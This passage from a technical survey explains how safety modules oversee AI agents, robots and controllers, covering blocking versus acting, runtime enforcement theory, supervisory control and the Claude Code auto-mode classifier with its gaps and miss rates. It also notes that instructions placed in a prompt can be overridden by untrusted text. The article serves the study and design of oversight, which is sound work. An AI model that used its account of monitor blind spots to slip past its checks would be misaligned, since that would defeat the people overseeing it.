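# Safety Layers That Can Only Block and Safety Modules That Can Act

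## What a safety module sees and what it may do

A safety module is a separate component that monitors an AI system, a robot or a human operator and intervenes when it predicts harm. Engineers add one because they can rarely prove in advance that a complicated controller will behave well in every situation, and a small component with one job is easier to get right. Safety modules are called guardrails or content filters when used with language models, shields or safety filters in robotics, and enforcers in software research. Some can only block an action, while others can also act themselves, for instance by braking a car or switching off a machine.

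The difference matters most just after a module has stopped something. Suppose a chatbot drafts instructions for making a poison, and a filter withholds the draft. The user gets a refusal or a blank, and nothing else changes. Now suppose the software driving a car orders a sharp turn, and a filter blocks the order as dangerous. The car keeps moving, and if there is an obstacle ahead, the block may have made things worse. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) use almost this case in *From Refusal to Recovery* to argue against guardrails that only refuse, because an AI agent that declines to steer a fast car near an obstacle can cause a crash through inaction.

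The *policy* is the system under oversight that chooses actions, such as a language model, a robot controller or a human pilot. A *proposal* is an action that the policy has chosen but that has not yet taken effect, such as the drafted answer or the steering order. The *monitor* is the part of the safety module that detects whether a proposal or a situation is dangerous. Like a smoke alarm, it cannot intervene on its own. The *safety module* consists of the monitor and whatever lets it change what takes effect. The *default action* is what happens when the module blocks a proposal and puts nothing in its place. The chatbot stays silent, and the car continues its current motion.

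In software, the default action is often harmless. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical cycle for an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by calling other programs). The monitor suspends each call, works out the state that the call would produce, and either commits that state or discards it. If the monitor blocks the call, the state stays the same, and the agent receives an explanation so that it can try something else.

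A moving car has no such pause. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated cruise control that must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. Nine seconds in, with the gap at about 79 metres, the controller issues a command to accelerate. The module blocks it and emits a "stutter", which keeps the previous command in force. That command was to cruise, and at that speed the gap had been shrinking by roughly 5.5 metres a second. With no further command, the car would have broken the 10-metre rule about twelve and a half seconds after a correct block. If the last accepted command had been "accelerate", the stutter would have kept the car accelerating.

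The driver-assistance system openpilot steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A small board called the panda sits between its computer and the car's internal network. The board passes control messages only while the driver has cruise control on, and stops as soon as the driver touches the brake. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* tells developers that in a system of this type "doing nothing is always a safe option". That holds because a driver is there to take over, which would not be the case in an empty car. The driver still needs time to react, so the system's documentation page, *Safety*, also sets limits on how hard the software may steer. Even at the maximum, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move one metre sideways.

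### What it can put into effect, and when

The modules in these examples differ in two ways, one of which is what they can put into effect. The most limited modules can only let a proposal through or block it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) formalizes this as a monitor that may delete actions from the policy's sequence but never add any. If the policy proposes *a*, *b*, *c*, the result may be the sequence *a*, *c* or nothing at all, but never *a*, *d*. Other modules can replace the proposal, halt the system, or choose any action from their own set.

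What a safety module can enforce depends partly on how it is connected to the system. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, sorts a system's events into those a module can suppress, those it can cause, and those it can only observe. Take the rule "if the tank overheats, the alarm sounds". Software cannot suppress the overheating, so however good the module's monitor is, it can guarantee the rule only if it can sound the alarm itself.

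Delaying an action falls somewhere between blocking and acting. *Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling language-model agents, points out that a module that can only release or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the agent proposes it. A module that can hold an outgoing payment and release it later has time to find out more, so it can enforce more rules. It adds no action of its own, but it changes when things happen. If it finally refuses the payment, it has to tell the agent, which would otherwise carry on as though the money had been sent.

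Modules also differ in when they may act. A reactive module acts only in response to something the policy does. A proactive one can act at any time, which Hublet and colleagues consider crucial for rules with deadlines, since a deadline can pass while the policy does nothing. The cruise control example shows the same need within fractions of a second. At about 10.67 seconds, the module of Sarwar and colleagues inserts "decelerate" although the controller has sent no command to edit. A reactive module would have had to wait for the controller's next clock tick, at 11 seconds. If the controller sent messages only to request a change, the wait might have been much longer.

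The answers to both questions give four kinds of intervention.

| Intervention | What the module can put into effect | When it may act | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The proposal or nothing | Only in reply to a proposal | A cash machine refuses a withdrawal above the daily limit |
| Substitution | The proposal or another action in its place | Only in reply to a proposal | A limiter holds a van at 100 km/h while the driver presses for 120 |
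| Shutdown | A halt | In reply or at any time, depending on the design | A treadmill cuts its motor when the runner's safety clip comes loose |
| Rescue | Any action in the module's repertoire | At any time | A car brakes before a collision although the driver has not touched the pedal |

A *veto-only layer* can only block actions. An *initiating module* can carry out actions that the policy did not propose. Substitution, shutdown and rescue all require an initiating module, although a module that only substitutes must still wait for the policy to propose an action. A module's *fallback policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions once it has taken over.

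A safety module's name is a poor guide to what it may do. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review of methods from robotics, defines a safety filter as an automatic process that modifies a system's intended control action to prevent a catastrophic failure. Such a filter can at least substitute one action for another, whereas a filter around a chatbot usually blocks. Pandya and colleagues complain that most language-model guardrails detect when something is unsafe but leave open what to do next.

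Real products also combine the rows of the table. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second language model, the classifier, checks risky actions before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a human. If the agent is running where no human can answer, the software ends the process.

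### When a veto becomes a command, and when a halt becomes an act

A safety module that can only block commands has less power than one that can issue them, as long as the policy has other commands to choose from. Sarwar and colleagues' cruise control has six possible commands: accelerate, decelerate, cruise, brake, stop and stutter. Suppose the controller must send one of them at every tick and the module blocks five. The controller then has to send the sixth, so the module has determined what the car will do just as if it had issued that command itself.

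The mathematics of an ideal filter gives the same result. In the formulation of Hsu and colleagues, let S(x) be the set of actions from the current state x after which the system can still avoid harm indefinitely. The filter passes the policy's action u if u belongs to S(x), and otherwise returns some member of S(x). When S(x) contains a single action a, the filter returns a whatever the policy proposes. When S(x) is empty, no action can guarantee safety. For example, S(x) is already empty for a drone flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it, even though it has not hit anything yet.

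Blocking is only a veto while the policy still has a real choice, and the most common real choice is to do nothing. A chatbot can nearly always do nothing, but a controller that must issue a command at every time step cannot, so whoever writes its blocking rules is choosing part of its behaviour. Their influence grows gradually as the rules block more commands. If a car's controller has six possible commands, blocking one hardly steers the car, but blocking four steers it a great deal.

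Halting can be more than a veto, even when it looks like one. Ending a program seems only to block whatever it would have done next, but cutting the fuel to an aircraft engine in flight clearly does more.

One way to distinguish blocking from acting is to ask what would have happened if the policy had made no more proposals. A program that computes and prints would have stopped printing, so halting it has the same result and counts as blocking. An aircraft engine would have kept running with the pilot's hands off the controls. A module that cuts the fuel causes a loss of thrust that nobody proposed, and because this act has consequences of its own, it belongs under shutdown.

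The test classifies interventions but doesn't determine which are safe. Ending the program that balances a two-legged robot makes the robot fall, yet it counts as blocking because the robot would also fall if the program stopped sending commands.

Some systems cannot be halted. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) deals with programs that must respond to their environment in every cycle. An enforcer for such a program can neither stop it nor delay its output, so it has to correct an error the instant it appears. In practice, this leads designers to replace a bad output instead of blocking it, because the program must output something in every cycle.

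### The reference monitor

Whatever a module is allowed to do, it is useless if proposals can get around it. The classic statement of what this requires comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that one of those users might be hostile. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

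- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs every time.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The second condition is strict because, Anderson argues, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself be tamper-proof and small enough to test. The report's example of failure is the HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even while doing work on a user's behalf. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

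The same condition still fails half a century later. In 2022 an attacker took the personal data of about a third of Australia's population from the telecommunications company Optus. Hublet, Basin and colleagues recount in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement* that the company had an access check, but because of a coding error an old internet-facing interface never invoked it. Even a flawless decision rule cannot stop an action that never reaches it, so they propose verifying the part that intercepts actions separately from the part that decides.

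For AI agents, the first decision is where to put the check. A line in the agent's instructions forbidding some action is not a reference monitor, because it reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted text it should control, and that text can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the mechanism must sit outside the model and cover every path. *AgentBouncer* (2026) puts it at the system calls a running program uses to open files or start processes, with a proxy for network traffic. At that level it can refuse one harmful operation within a tool's run and let the rest proceed.

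Claude Code's auto mode makes a different tradeoff by skipping the classifier when Claude reads files or edits them inside the project folder. This saves time, and users can review the edits afterwards. Users' own permission rules had left much larger gaps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that permitted any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. Auto mode suspends these rules while it is on.

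Anthropic also limits what the classifier receives. It gets the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own prose or the results that its tools return, so that persuasive or hostile text cannot sway the verdict. The classifier therefore lacks some context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the job's number from a real query or made it up.

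No such design can meet the demand for something small enough to analyse completely, because the classifier is a large language model. Its reliability has to be measured rather than proved. In a controlled test, Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while paid human testers who saw the same commands stopped 143. Although auto mode let 116 commands through, the result is a strong reason to prefer it to a person clicking through prompts. It doesn't provide the kind of assurance Anderson wanted.

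Robots allow simpler barriers. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) suggests measuring the share of critical hazards that have at least one barrier that does not rely on the learned policy: a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit or interlock, a separately enforced cap on speed or force, or an independent filter. For any other critical hazard, the safety argument still depends on the policy behaving well.

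Anderson's conditions concern what a program tries to do, which is enough for a veto-only layer. A module that may act at any time also needs a clock and information about the world, because danger can grow while the policy proposes nothing. For example, the cruise-control module of Sarwar and colleagues reads speed, acceleration and distance as well as the controller's commands. Such a module also needs its own route to the brakes that the policy cannot cut off.

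## Which rules can be enforced by blocking alone

A module that can only block can enforce rules that forbid things, but not rules that require something to happen. A theory from computer security defines this distinction exactly and shows how much more a module can guarantee when it can add actions or hold them back.

### Safety and liveness

The theory treats the policy as a program and calls the sequence of actions it takes an *execution*, such as "open the file, read it, close it". An execution may be finite, or infinite if the program is a server that never shuts down. Any beginning of an execution is a *prefix* of it. A rule divides executions into valid and invalid ones. Computer scientists call such a rule a "security policy", but here "policy" means the program that chooses actions.

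A *safety property* is a rule that nothing bad ever happens. In a paper from 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives the example of a program that must not send messages once it has read a file. After the first forbidden message the execution is invalid, and nothing the program does later can repair it. Write P(σ) for "the execution σ is valid", ¬ for "not", and σ′ ≼ σ for "σ′ is a prefix of σ". Then P is a safety property if

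∀σ: ¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃ finite σ′ ≼ σ: ∀τ ≽ σ′: ¬P(τ).

In words, every invalid execution has a finite prefix that no continuation can make valid.

A *liveness property* is a rule that something good eventually happens, for instance that a program closes every file it opens. P is a liveness property if

∀ finite σ: ∃τ ≽ σ: P(τ).

If a rule requires a program to close a file eventually, nobody who watches for a finite time can establish that the program has broken the rule, because it may still close the file, whatever it has done so far.

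"Safety" and "liveness" are technical terms that don't indicate how much is at stake. Breaking the safety property "never print the letter q" harms nobody, while a life may depend on the liveness property "an ambulance eventually comes". Many rules combine the two, such as "withdraw at most 500 euros a day, and log every withdrawal". Alpern and Schneider proved in the 1980s that every rule about single executions can be split into one safety property and one liveness property.

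No module of this kind can enforce a rule about several executions at once. For example, whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different, and a module observes only the run that takes place. It can still enforce a stricter rule that makes leaks impossible, such as one that forbids any output after the program has read the secret.

### Sound and transparent enforcement

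A module that blocked everything would keep a program within any safety property that allows it to do nothing, and would be useless. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, therefore set two requirements. Enforcement is *sound* if everything that takes effect obeys the rule. It is *transparent* if an execution that was valid to begin with keeps its meaning. The second requirement leaves some latitude: closing a file twice may amount to closing it once, and two independent actions may be able to swap places. If the module turns the proposed sequence σ into the output τ, soundness means that P(τ) always holds, and transparency means

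P(σ) ⇒ σ ≅ τ,

where ≅ stands for "equivalent for the purposes of this system".

Transparency only requires a blocking module to preserve valid executions. If the program was going to break the rule, any valid output counts as correct, including no output. Khoury and Hallé argue in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* that this is too permissive, and that a practical blocking module should remove only the offending actions and preserve the rest of the run. Even this stricter standard covers only the sequence of actions, not the state in which the block leaves the user or the machine.

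### Why a halt can enforce only safety properties

Schneider analysed modules that check each action just before it takes effect and then either let it through or end the program. He proved that such a module can enforce only rules that are safety properties.

The reason is that the module cannot undo a halt. Suppose a program must close a file it has opened but hasn't done so yet. The execution is invalid now but may become valid later, and the module has no information about whether the program will close the file. If the module halts the program, it may cut off a run that was about to close the file, so enforcement isn't transparent. If the module lets the program continue, the program may end with the file still open, so enforcement isn't sound. This problem doesn't arise with a safety property, because if an action would make the execution invalid, no later action could make it valid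 again.

If a rule can be enforced by blocking alone, every prefix of a valid execution must also be valid, so the program may stop at any point without breaking the rule. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) proves the same for AI safeguards that accept or reject a system's actions. A safeguard that permits a run also permits every beginning of that run. For a chatbot, half an answer is rarely worse than a whole one. But a safeguard that permits a surgical robot to complete an operation must also permit it to stop after the incision, which could harm the patient.

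Schneider's example from commerce has the same gap. A module can enforce the rule that, after a customer pays, the seller's program may do nothing except deliver the service. A program obeys this rule even if it takes the money and then stops. The customer would prefer a rule that payment guarantees delivery, but that is not a safety property, so blocking cannot enforce it.

He also considered modules that, instead of ending the program, notify it of a forbidden step so that it can try another. Adding this response does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules. Agents such as Claude Code receive an explanation after a block, which may help them finish their work but does not add to what the block can guarantee.

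Within these limits, blocking has advantages. Several halting modules in a row enforce all their rules together, so engineers can build a complicated rule from simple ones. A module that blocks too much still enforces a safety property soundly, although it loses transparency. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) gives a procedure that automatically turns any rule from the safety part of a widely used logic into a module that enforces it by dropping actions. One of the paper's rules is that a server must answer each request before it takes the next. A module can block a second request until the server has answered the first, but if the server never answers, a module that only drops actions cannot send the answer itself.

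Safety properties can also depend on a long history. *VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that use "skills" (packaged instructions and scripts), examines the whole execution to check rules about the order of actions. In tests on real agent runs, it found 95.8% of violations, and about one in ten of its reports was wrong. The theorems assume a monitor that makes no such mistakes.

### Four modules and one withdrawal

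Ligatti and colleagues asked what a module gains from powers beyond halting. They defined four kinds of module, which they call automata because each is a state machine that reads the program's actions one at a time:

- A *truncation automaton* can let an action through or halt the program. This is Schneider's module.
- A *suppression automaton* can also drop a single action and let the program carry on.
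- An *insertion automaton* can let an action through, halt the program, or add actions of its own. It cannot drop one action and let the program continue.
- An *edit automaton* can both add and drop actions.

Truncation and suppression automata are veto-only layers, while insertion and edit automata are initiating modules. All four are reactive.

Suppose a bank's program can withdraw money, show a menu and write a log entry. The rule is that every withdrawal must have its own log entry, written before or after it. This is not a safety property, because "withdraw" alone breaks the rule but "withdraw, log" satisfies it. A correct run and a faulty run can both withdraw money and then show the menu, and they look the same until the correct run writes its log entry and the faulty one doesn't.

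| Module and method | What takes effect in the faulty run | What takes effect in the correct run |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation: halt at the withdrawal | Nothing | Nothing |
| Suppression: drop the withdrawal | Menu | Menu, log |
| Insertion: write an entry first | Log, withdraw, menu | Log, withdraw, menu, log |
| Edit: hold the withdrawal until the entry arrives | Menu | Menu, withdraw, log |
| Edit: write an entry first and drop the program's own | Log, withdraw, menu | Log, withdraw, menu |

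The truncation automaton must either halt at the withdrawal or allow it. Halting prevents an unlogged withdrawal but also stops the correct program. If the automaton allows the withdrawal, halting later can neither return the money nor add the missing log entry. The same automaton could enforce a different rule, "log before you withdraw", because a withdrawal without an earlier entry violates that rule permanently. Designers who have only a blocking module can sometimes recast a liveness rule as a safety rule in this way, though here the log may then contain an entry for a withdrawal that never took place.

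The suppression automaton keeps the program running, so the menu appears, but in the correct run it leaves a log entry for a withdrawal it has dropped. Suppression works when the dropped action was unnecessary. For example, Ligatti and colleagues describe a system that requires an authenticated login. The module drops any unauthenticated login, and the user loses nothing if an authenticated one follows.

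The insertion automaton repairs the faulty run by writing the missing entry itself. In the correct run, the program then adds its own entry, so the log shows two. The duplicate is harmless if the bank's system ignores it, but it spoils a correct run if an accountant adds up the entries. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate the harmless case with a San Francisco cable car, where each passenger must show a ticket. A module can show the ticket for the passenger because showing it twice changes nothing.

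The edit automaton can succeed in two ways, provided that the order of the three actions doesn't matter. It can hold back the withdrawal until the log entry arrives and then release both, or it can write the entry itself and drop the program's duplicate. Both methods are sound and transparent, so they are equally correct under the theory. But the faulty program's customer gets no money with the first method, and gets money and a record of it with the second, so the designer has to choose between them on other grounds.

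Holding back is a very general method. The module suppresses everything until the accumulated sequence is valid and then releases it all at once. For programs that always finish, Ligatti and colleagues showed in 2003 that an edit automaton can enforce any rule that allows the program to do nothing and whose validity a computer can check. A program that runs for ever is harder to deal with, since the moment of release may never come. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, proved that edit automata can enforce every *reasonable infinite renewal property*. "Reasonable" means that a computer can check the rule and that doing nothing is valid. A renewal property is one for which

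∀ infinite σ: P(σ) ⇔ {σ′ ≼ σ : P(σ′)} is infinite.

Under a renewal property, an infinite execution is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where the execution so far is valid. At each such point, the module can release what it has been holding. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties and some rules that are neither. The module can also enforce a few rules that are not renewal properties. If only one valid continuation remains and the module can compute it, the module can stop taking input from the program and produce that continuation itself.

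The logging rule is no longer a renewal rule if the program can keep starting a new withdrawal before it has logged the previous one: withdraw 1, withdraw 2, log 1, withdraw 3, log 2, and so on. Every withdrawal eventually gets its entry, but after the first withdrawal at least one entry is always outstanding. A module that waits until none is outstanding will wait forever and block a valid program. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that opens and closes resources in the same staggered pattern. The problem disappears if the program logs each withdrawal before starting the next.

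### Actions that cannot wait

Edit automata gain much of their power from holding an action back while reporting to the program that it has succeeded. Databases similarly collect the steps of a transaction and make them visible only once it is complete.

The pretence fails when the program needs a real result. Suppose the bank's program logs the amount that the cash dispenser reports having paid out. The program can't write the log entry until it receives that report, and the module won't let the dispenser pay until the entry is written, so neither can proceed unless the module makes up the report.

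Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email. A module cannot pretend to send a message and see what the program does with the reply before deciding whether to allow the message, because no reply comes unless the message is really sent. Delay also changes the effect of some actions, such as an order to buy shares at the market price, which may be different an hour later.

When no delay is acceptable, the module has to pass each action of a valid execution before it considers the next one. Ligatti and colleagues call this *precise enforcement*. If the program might do anything at any moment, the extra powers add nothing under precise enforcement, and all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties. To enforce any other property, the module would have to alter an invalid beginning in case the program stopped there, but it would also have to pass that beginning unchanged in case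 a valid continuation followed.

Knowing in advance how a program will behave can make more rules enforceable by blocking alone. For example, if engineers have added a "close file" command at every exit of every program, even a truncation automaton can safely let a file stay open for a while. Engineers have no comparable assurance about a language model's future tool calls.

Most AI agents that use tools work under these conditions, because they choose each call in the light of the last result. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the theory to them. The module in this analysis decides before each irreversible call whether to allow it, block it or substitute another. If its monitor judges correctly, it can enforce exactly those safety properties whose history its memory can track. That covers a good deal:

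- no transfers to any one recipient beyond a daily cap,
- no messages after the user has revoked access,
- no personal data in emails to unapproved recipients, as long as the monitor can recognise personal data.

Blocking alone cannot enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The module cannot retract a payment once it has gone out, and blocking the payment obstructs an agent that would have confirmed it. Letting the module substitute actions may make it less disruptive, but Ray proves that this does not enlarge the class of enforceable rules.

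Ray's proof assumes that a block has no external effect, and it does not consider delays or the agent's later attempts. Under that assumption, a block is always a safe default, but the assumption fails for the cruise control.

### Four kinds of action

Schneider's theorem assumes that the module can stop any action the program takes, and the results on edit automata assume that it can also produce any action itself. Real modules can stop or produce only some actions. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates actions that a module can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Khoury and Hallé extended this to four kinds of action.

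| Kind of action | Can the module add it? | Can the module block it? | Example | What the module can enforce if all actions are of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | Yes | Yes | Opening a file | All reasonable renewal properties, plus the small exception |
| Suppressible | No | Yes | Sending an email | Safety properties |
| Insertable | Yes | No | A delay before a request is processed | Rules that it can keep by adding actions |
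| Observable | No | No | A tick of the clock | Only a rule that nothing can break |

The entry for insertable actions is based on a looser standard of transparency, which lets the module add actions to a valid execution as long as it keeps all the program's own actions.

How an action is classified depends as much on the module's access as on the action itself. A module can insert a log entry only if it has the account details and permission to write to the log. If each entry needs a digital signature and the module lacks the key, it cannot write the entry, so the edit automaton in the bank example can only hold back the withdrawal. If it cannot do that either, it cannot enforce the logging rule. Khoury and Hallé prove that more control over any single action never shrinks the set of enforceable rules.

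A module that can add actions can sometimes enforce a safety property without blocking anything. Suppose a rule forbids two withdrawals in a row. For rules of this form, Khoury and Hallé's method adds another action after each withdrawal, such as showing the menu. A module can also enforce the rule "write only to open files" by opening the file just before the program writes to it.

A module can sometimes enforce a rule that involves events it can only observe. One of Basin and colleagues' rules bars any login for three units of time after a failed attempt. The module cannot prevent the failure or stop the clock, but it can refuse logins until enough time has passed. To enforce a rule, the module must be able to block the event that would make the execution invalid. Under the cruise control's 10-metre rule, that event is the gap closing, which is not a command, so blocking cannot enforce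 the rule even though it is formally a safety property. Schneider had already noted that some safety properties are unenforceable for this reason. His example was a deadline in seconds, which is unenforceable because no module can stop the clock.

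## Events that cannot be forbidden: deadlines and forcing

A factory's control software can block a machine from starting, but it cannot block a running machine from breaking down. Control engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, when Ramadge and Wonham founded *supervisory control theory*. The theory separates events that a safety module can block from those it cannot, and gives an exact test for when blocking is enough.

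### Blocking early enough

Engineers call the system under oversight the *plant* and the safety module the *supervisor*. The plant produces events one at a time. After each event, the supervisor can disable some of the events that might come next, and the plant then produces one of the rest. Because the supervisor never selects the next event itself, it is a veto-only layer.

An event is *controllable* if the supervisor can disable it, and *uncontrollable* if it cannot. Let K be the specification, meaning the set of complete runs that the designer wants to allow, and let pre(K) be the set of all beginnings of those runs. Write U for the set of uncontrollable events, E(s) for the events that the plant could produce after the history s, and su for s followed by u. Then K is controllable if

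∀s ∈ pre(K), ∀u ∈ U: u ∈ E(s) ⇒ su ∈ pre(K).

In words, as long as the plant has kept to the specification so far, no uncontrollable event that could come next breaks it.

Reniers and Cai (2024), in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, use a small manufacturing line as an example. Machine 1 makes a part, and machine 2 takes it for further work. The events "machine 1 finishes" and "machine 2 starts" must alternate, so that a second part never arrives while the first is still waiting. The supervisor can stop either machine from starting but cannot stop a running machine from finishing.

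Suppose one part is waiting and machine 1 is idle. Starting machine 1 breaks no rule, but once it is running it may finish at any moment, and the supervisor cannot prevent the second part from arriving. The supervisor therefore has to enforce the rule earlier, by blocking the start of machine 1 until machine 2 has taken the waiting part.

A specification that isn't controllable always has a largest controllable part, because combining any two controllable parts gives another controllable part. If the largest part is empty, blocking alone can't enforce the specification. If it isn't empty, the supervisor that enforces that part blocks as little as any blocking supervisor can.

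Supervisory control also partly addresses what happens after a block. Designers usually require the supervised plant to be *nonblocking*, meaning that it can still complete a task from every state it can reach. Despite its name, this requirement is unrelated to vetoes. A supervisor that kept the rule by permanently stopping the line with half-made parts on it would fail the requirement. Nonblocking guarantees only that a way to finish remains available, and the plant may still not follow it.

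### Forcing an event to happen first

A supervisor can do more if it can make some events happen. Reniers and Cai call an event *forcible* if the supervisor can trigger it before any other event that could come next. A supervisor may have the power to force events without the power to forbid them, or vice versa.

Crossing a street is both controllable and forcible. A pedestrian can hurry across in front of a slow car, or decide not to cross if the car is fast. Landing a plane is forcible but uncontrollable. A controller can order the plane to land within 15 minutes, but nobody can forbid it to land, because it has to come down eventually. A veto could at most keep it off a particular runway for a while.

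Let F be the set of forcible events. A specification K is *forcibly-controllable* if, for every history s in pre(K), at least one of two conditions holds:

- ∀u ∈ U: u ∈ E(s) ⇒ su ∈ pre(K), or
- (∃f ∈ F: sf ∈ pre(K)) ∧ (∀σ ∉ F: sσ ∉ pre(K)).

The first condition is the old one, that no uncontrollable event can break the specification at this point. The second applies at points where an uncontrollable event could break it. It requires that some forcible event keep the plant within the specification, and that the specification allow no unforcible event. Even harmless unforcible events must be excluded, because when the supervisor forces an event, it shuts out every unforcible alternative.

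Reniers and Cai prove that a supervisor can enforce a nonempty specification exactly and leave the plant nonblocking if and only if the specification is forcibly-controllable. If it isn't, it again has a largest forcibly-controllable part, which a supervisor can enforce unless it is empty.

On the manufacturing line, each of the two machines is either idle or busy and a part is either waiting or not, which makes eight combinations. A supervisor that can only disable events has to rule out both combinations in which machine 1 is busy while a part waits. If it can also force machine 2 to start, it can allow the one in which machine 2 is idle, because it can make machine 2 take the part before machine 1 finishes. It must still rule out the other, because machine 2 cannot be forced to start when it is already busy. A supervisor that could also force machine 2 to finish could allow all eight combinations.

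The gain from the first power is modest. The model has no clock, so machine 1 might finish at any instant, and the supervisor has to force machine 2 to start as soon as machine 1 is running. In the same paper's second case study, the machines can break down, and the supervisor may force the repair of machine 2 to prevent a pile-up. The model also leaves out the time this repair takes. It treats the repair as a single event that comes before machine 1 finishes, but the pile-up could happen during a real repair.

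A forced event also has to lead somewhere acceptable. Ordering a plane to land prevents it from running out of fuel only if there is a usable runway. The algorithm that Reniers and Cai give for building a supervisor takes account of this by working backwards:

1. It marks as bad every state from which the plant can no longer complete a task.
2. It marks a further state as bad if an uncontrollable event leads from it to a bad state and no forcible event leads anywhere better.
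3. It removes the bad states, along with the events that forcing would shut out, and repeats the process until nothing changes.

If the algorithm treats a state as safe because of a forced event and later finds that the event leads to a bad state, it marks the first state as bad too. The supervisor must then keep the plant from reaching that first state. This extra work doesn't raise the worst-case bound on computing time, which grows with the number of events and the square of the number of states, with or without forcing.

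When several forcible events would satisfy the specification, the finished supervisor lists them all, though it can force only one at a time. The theory doesn't rank them. If a plane could divert to either of two airports and still meet the specification, the choice between them has to be made on grounds outside the theory.

### Forcing with incomplete information

All of this assumes that the supervisor observes every event. Tong and Cai (2026) drop that assumption in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*. Their supervisor can force events but not disable them, a restriction they chose to keep forcing and disabling from complicating each other.

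A supervisor that cannot tell two histories apart has to force the same events after both. For example, a pedestrian halfway across a road may be unable to see whether a car is coming round the bend. If one is, the pedestrian must hurry. If the road is empty, the specification might also allow a pause to pick up a dropped glove. A rule to hurry whenever the view is blocked prevents the accident but also rules out the harmless pause, so the pedestrian can stay safe only by following a stricter specification than the original.

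Tong and Cai make this precise with a condition called *forcing consistency*. For each observation the supervisor might make, a single set of forcible events must work for every history consistent with that observation. If some events in the set are possible after a history, those possible events must be exactly the ones the specification allows next. If none is possible, the specification must allow every event the plant could produce next. A supervisor that enforces the specification exactly exists if and only if this condition holds.

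Unlike forcible-controllability, forcing consistency can be lost when two specifications are combined. As a result, there is generally no single most permissive supervisor. Designers may have to choose between two supervisors, each of which allows some harmless behaviour that the other prevents, based on which behaviour matters more.

### Acting when the system has done nothing

The passage of time is the uncontrollable event that matters most in practice. Some versions of supervisory control treat the tick of a clock as an event and let the supervisor force another event to happen before the next tick. Computer security researchers arrived at much the same idea by starting with modules that edit a program's actions.

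An edit automaton can hold back an action until the rule is satisfied, but a module cannot hold back a breakdown or a tick. *Optimal Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* therefore replaces transparency with a weaker requirement, *compliance*. The module keeps the controllable events in their original order and passes on each uncontrollable event as soon as it arrives, even if that puts it ahead of controllable events that arrived earlier.

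A module that has to meet deadlines must also be proactive. *In the Nick of Time* (2016) introduced an enforcer that acts before the deadline instead of compensating for the violation afterwards. Designers do not have to write a remedy for each rule, because the enforcer derives the required action from the rule itself. Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt (2024) developed this into a general account of enforcers that both prevent and cause actions.

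Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, describe how such an enforcer communicates with the system it oversees. There are three situations:

- Before an action that the enforcer can suppress, the system reports the action and waits. The enforcer may suppress it, add actions of its own, or do both.
- After an action that the enforcer cannot suppress, the system reports what has happened. The enforcer can only add actions.
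- Just before each tick of the clock, the enforcer may order an action even though the system has reported nothing.

In the third situation, the enforcer is proactive. The same paper distinguishes *provisions*, which depend only on the past and present, from *obligations*, which depend on what happens later. A reactive enforcer can handle a provision such as "Use data only with consent", but an obligation such as "Delete data within 30 days of a request" needs an enforcer that can act unprompted.

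### When "whenever A, then B" is enforceable

The simplest rule connecting two events is that whenever A happens, B happens at the same moment. An enforcer can guarantee this only if it can suppress A or cause B. If it can suppress A, it drops every A that comes without B. If it can cause B, it adds B whenever A occurs. If it can do neither, it cannot stop a system from breaking the rule by doing A without B.

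Whether a safety system can block an event or force one depends on what the rule is about. A shop's till can refuse to sell alcohol until the cashier has checked the customer's age, but it can't check the age itself. The overheating tank is the reverse case, because the system can sound the alarm but can't block the overheating.

An enforcer can't guarantee some reasonable-sounding rules, either by suppressing events or by causing them. One privacy rule in the case study by Hublet, Lima and colleagues requires a system to eventually use any personal data it collects, since data that nobody uses should not have been collected. In their set-up, the enforcer can't suppress the collection or cause the use. Forcing the use would also be strange for a privacy tool, because the system would process personal data just to justify having collected it.

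A deadline gives the enforcer time but doesn't change the powers it needs. In symbols, "after A, B within 30 seconds" is

always, for every x: A(x) → ◇[0,30] B(x),

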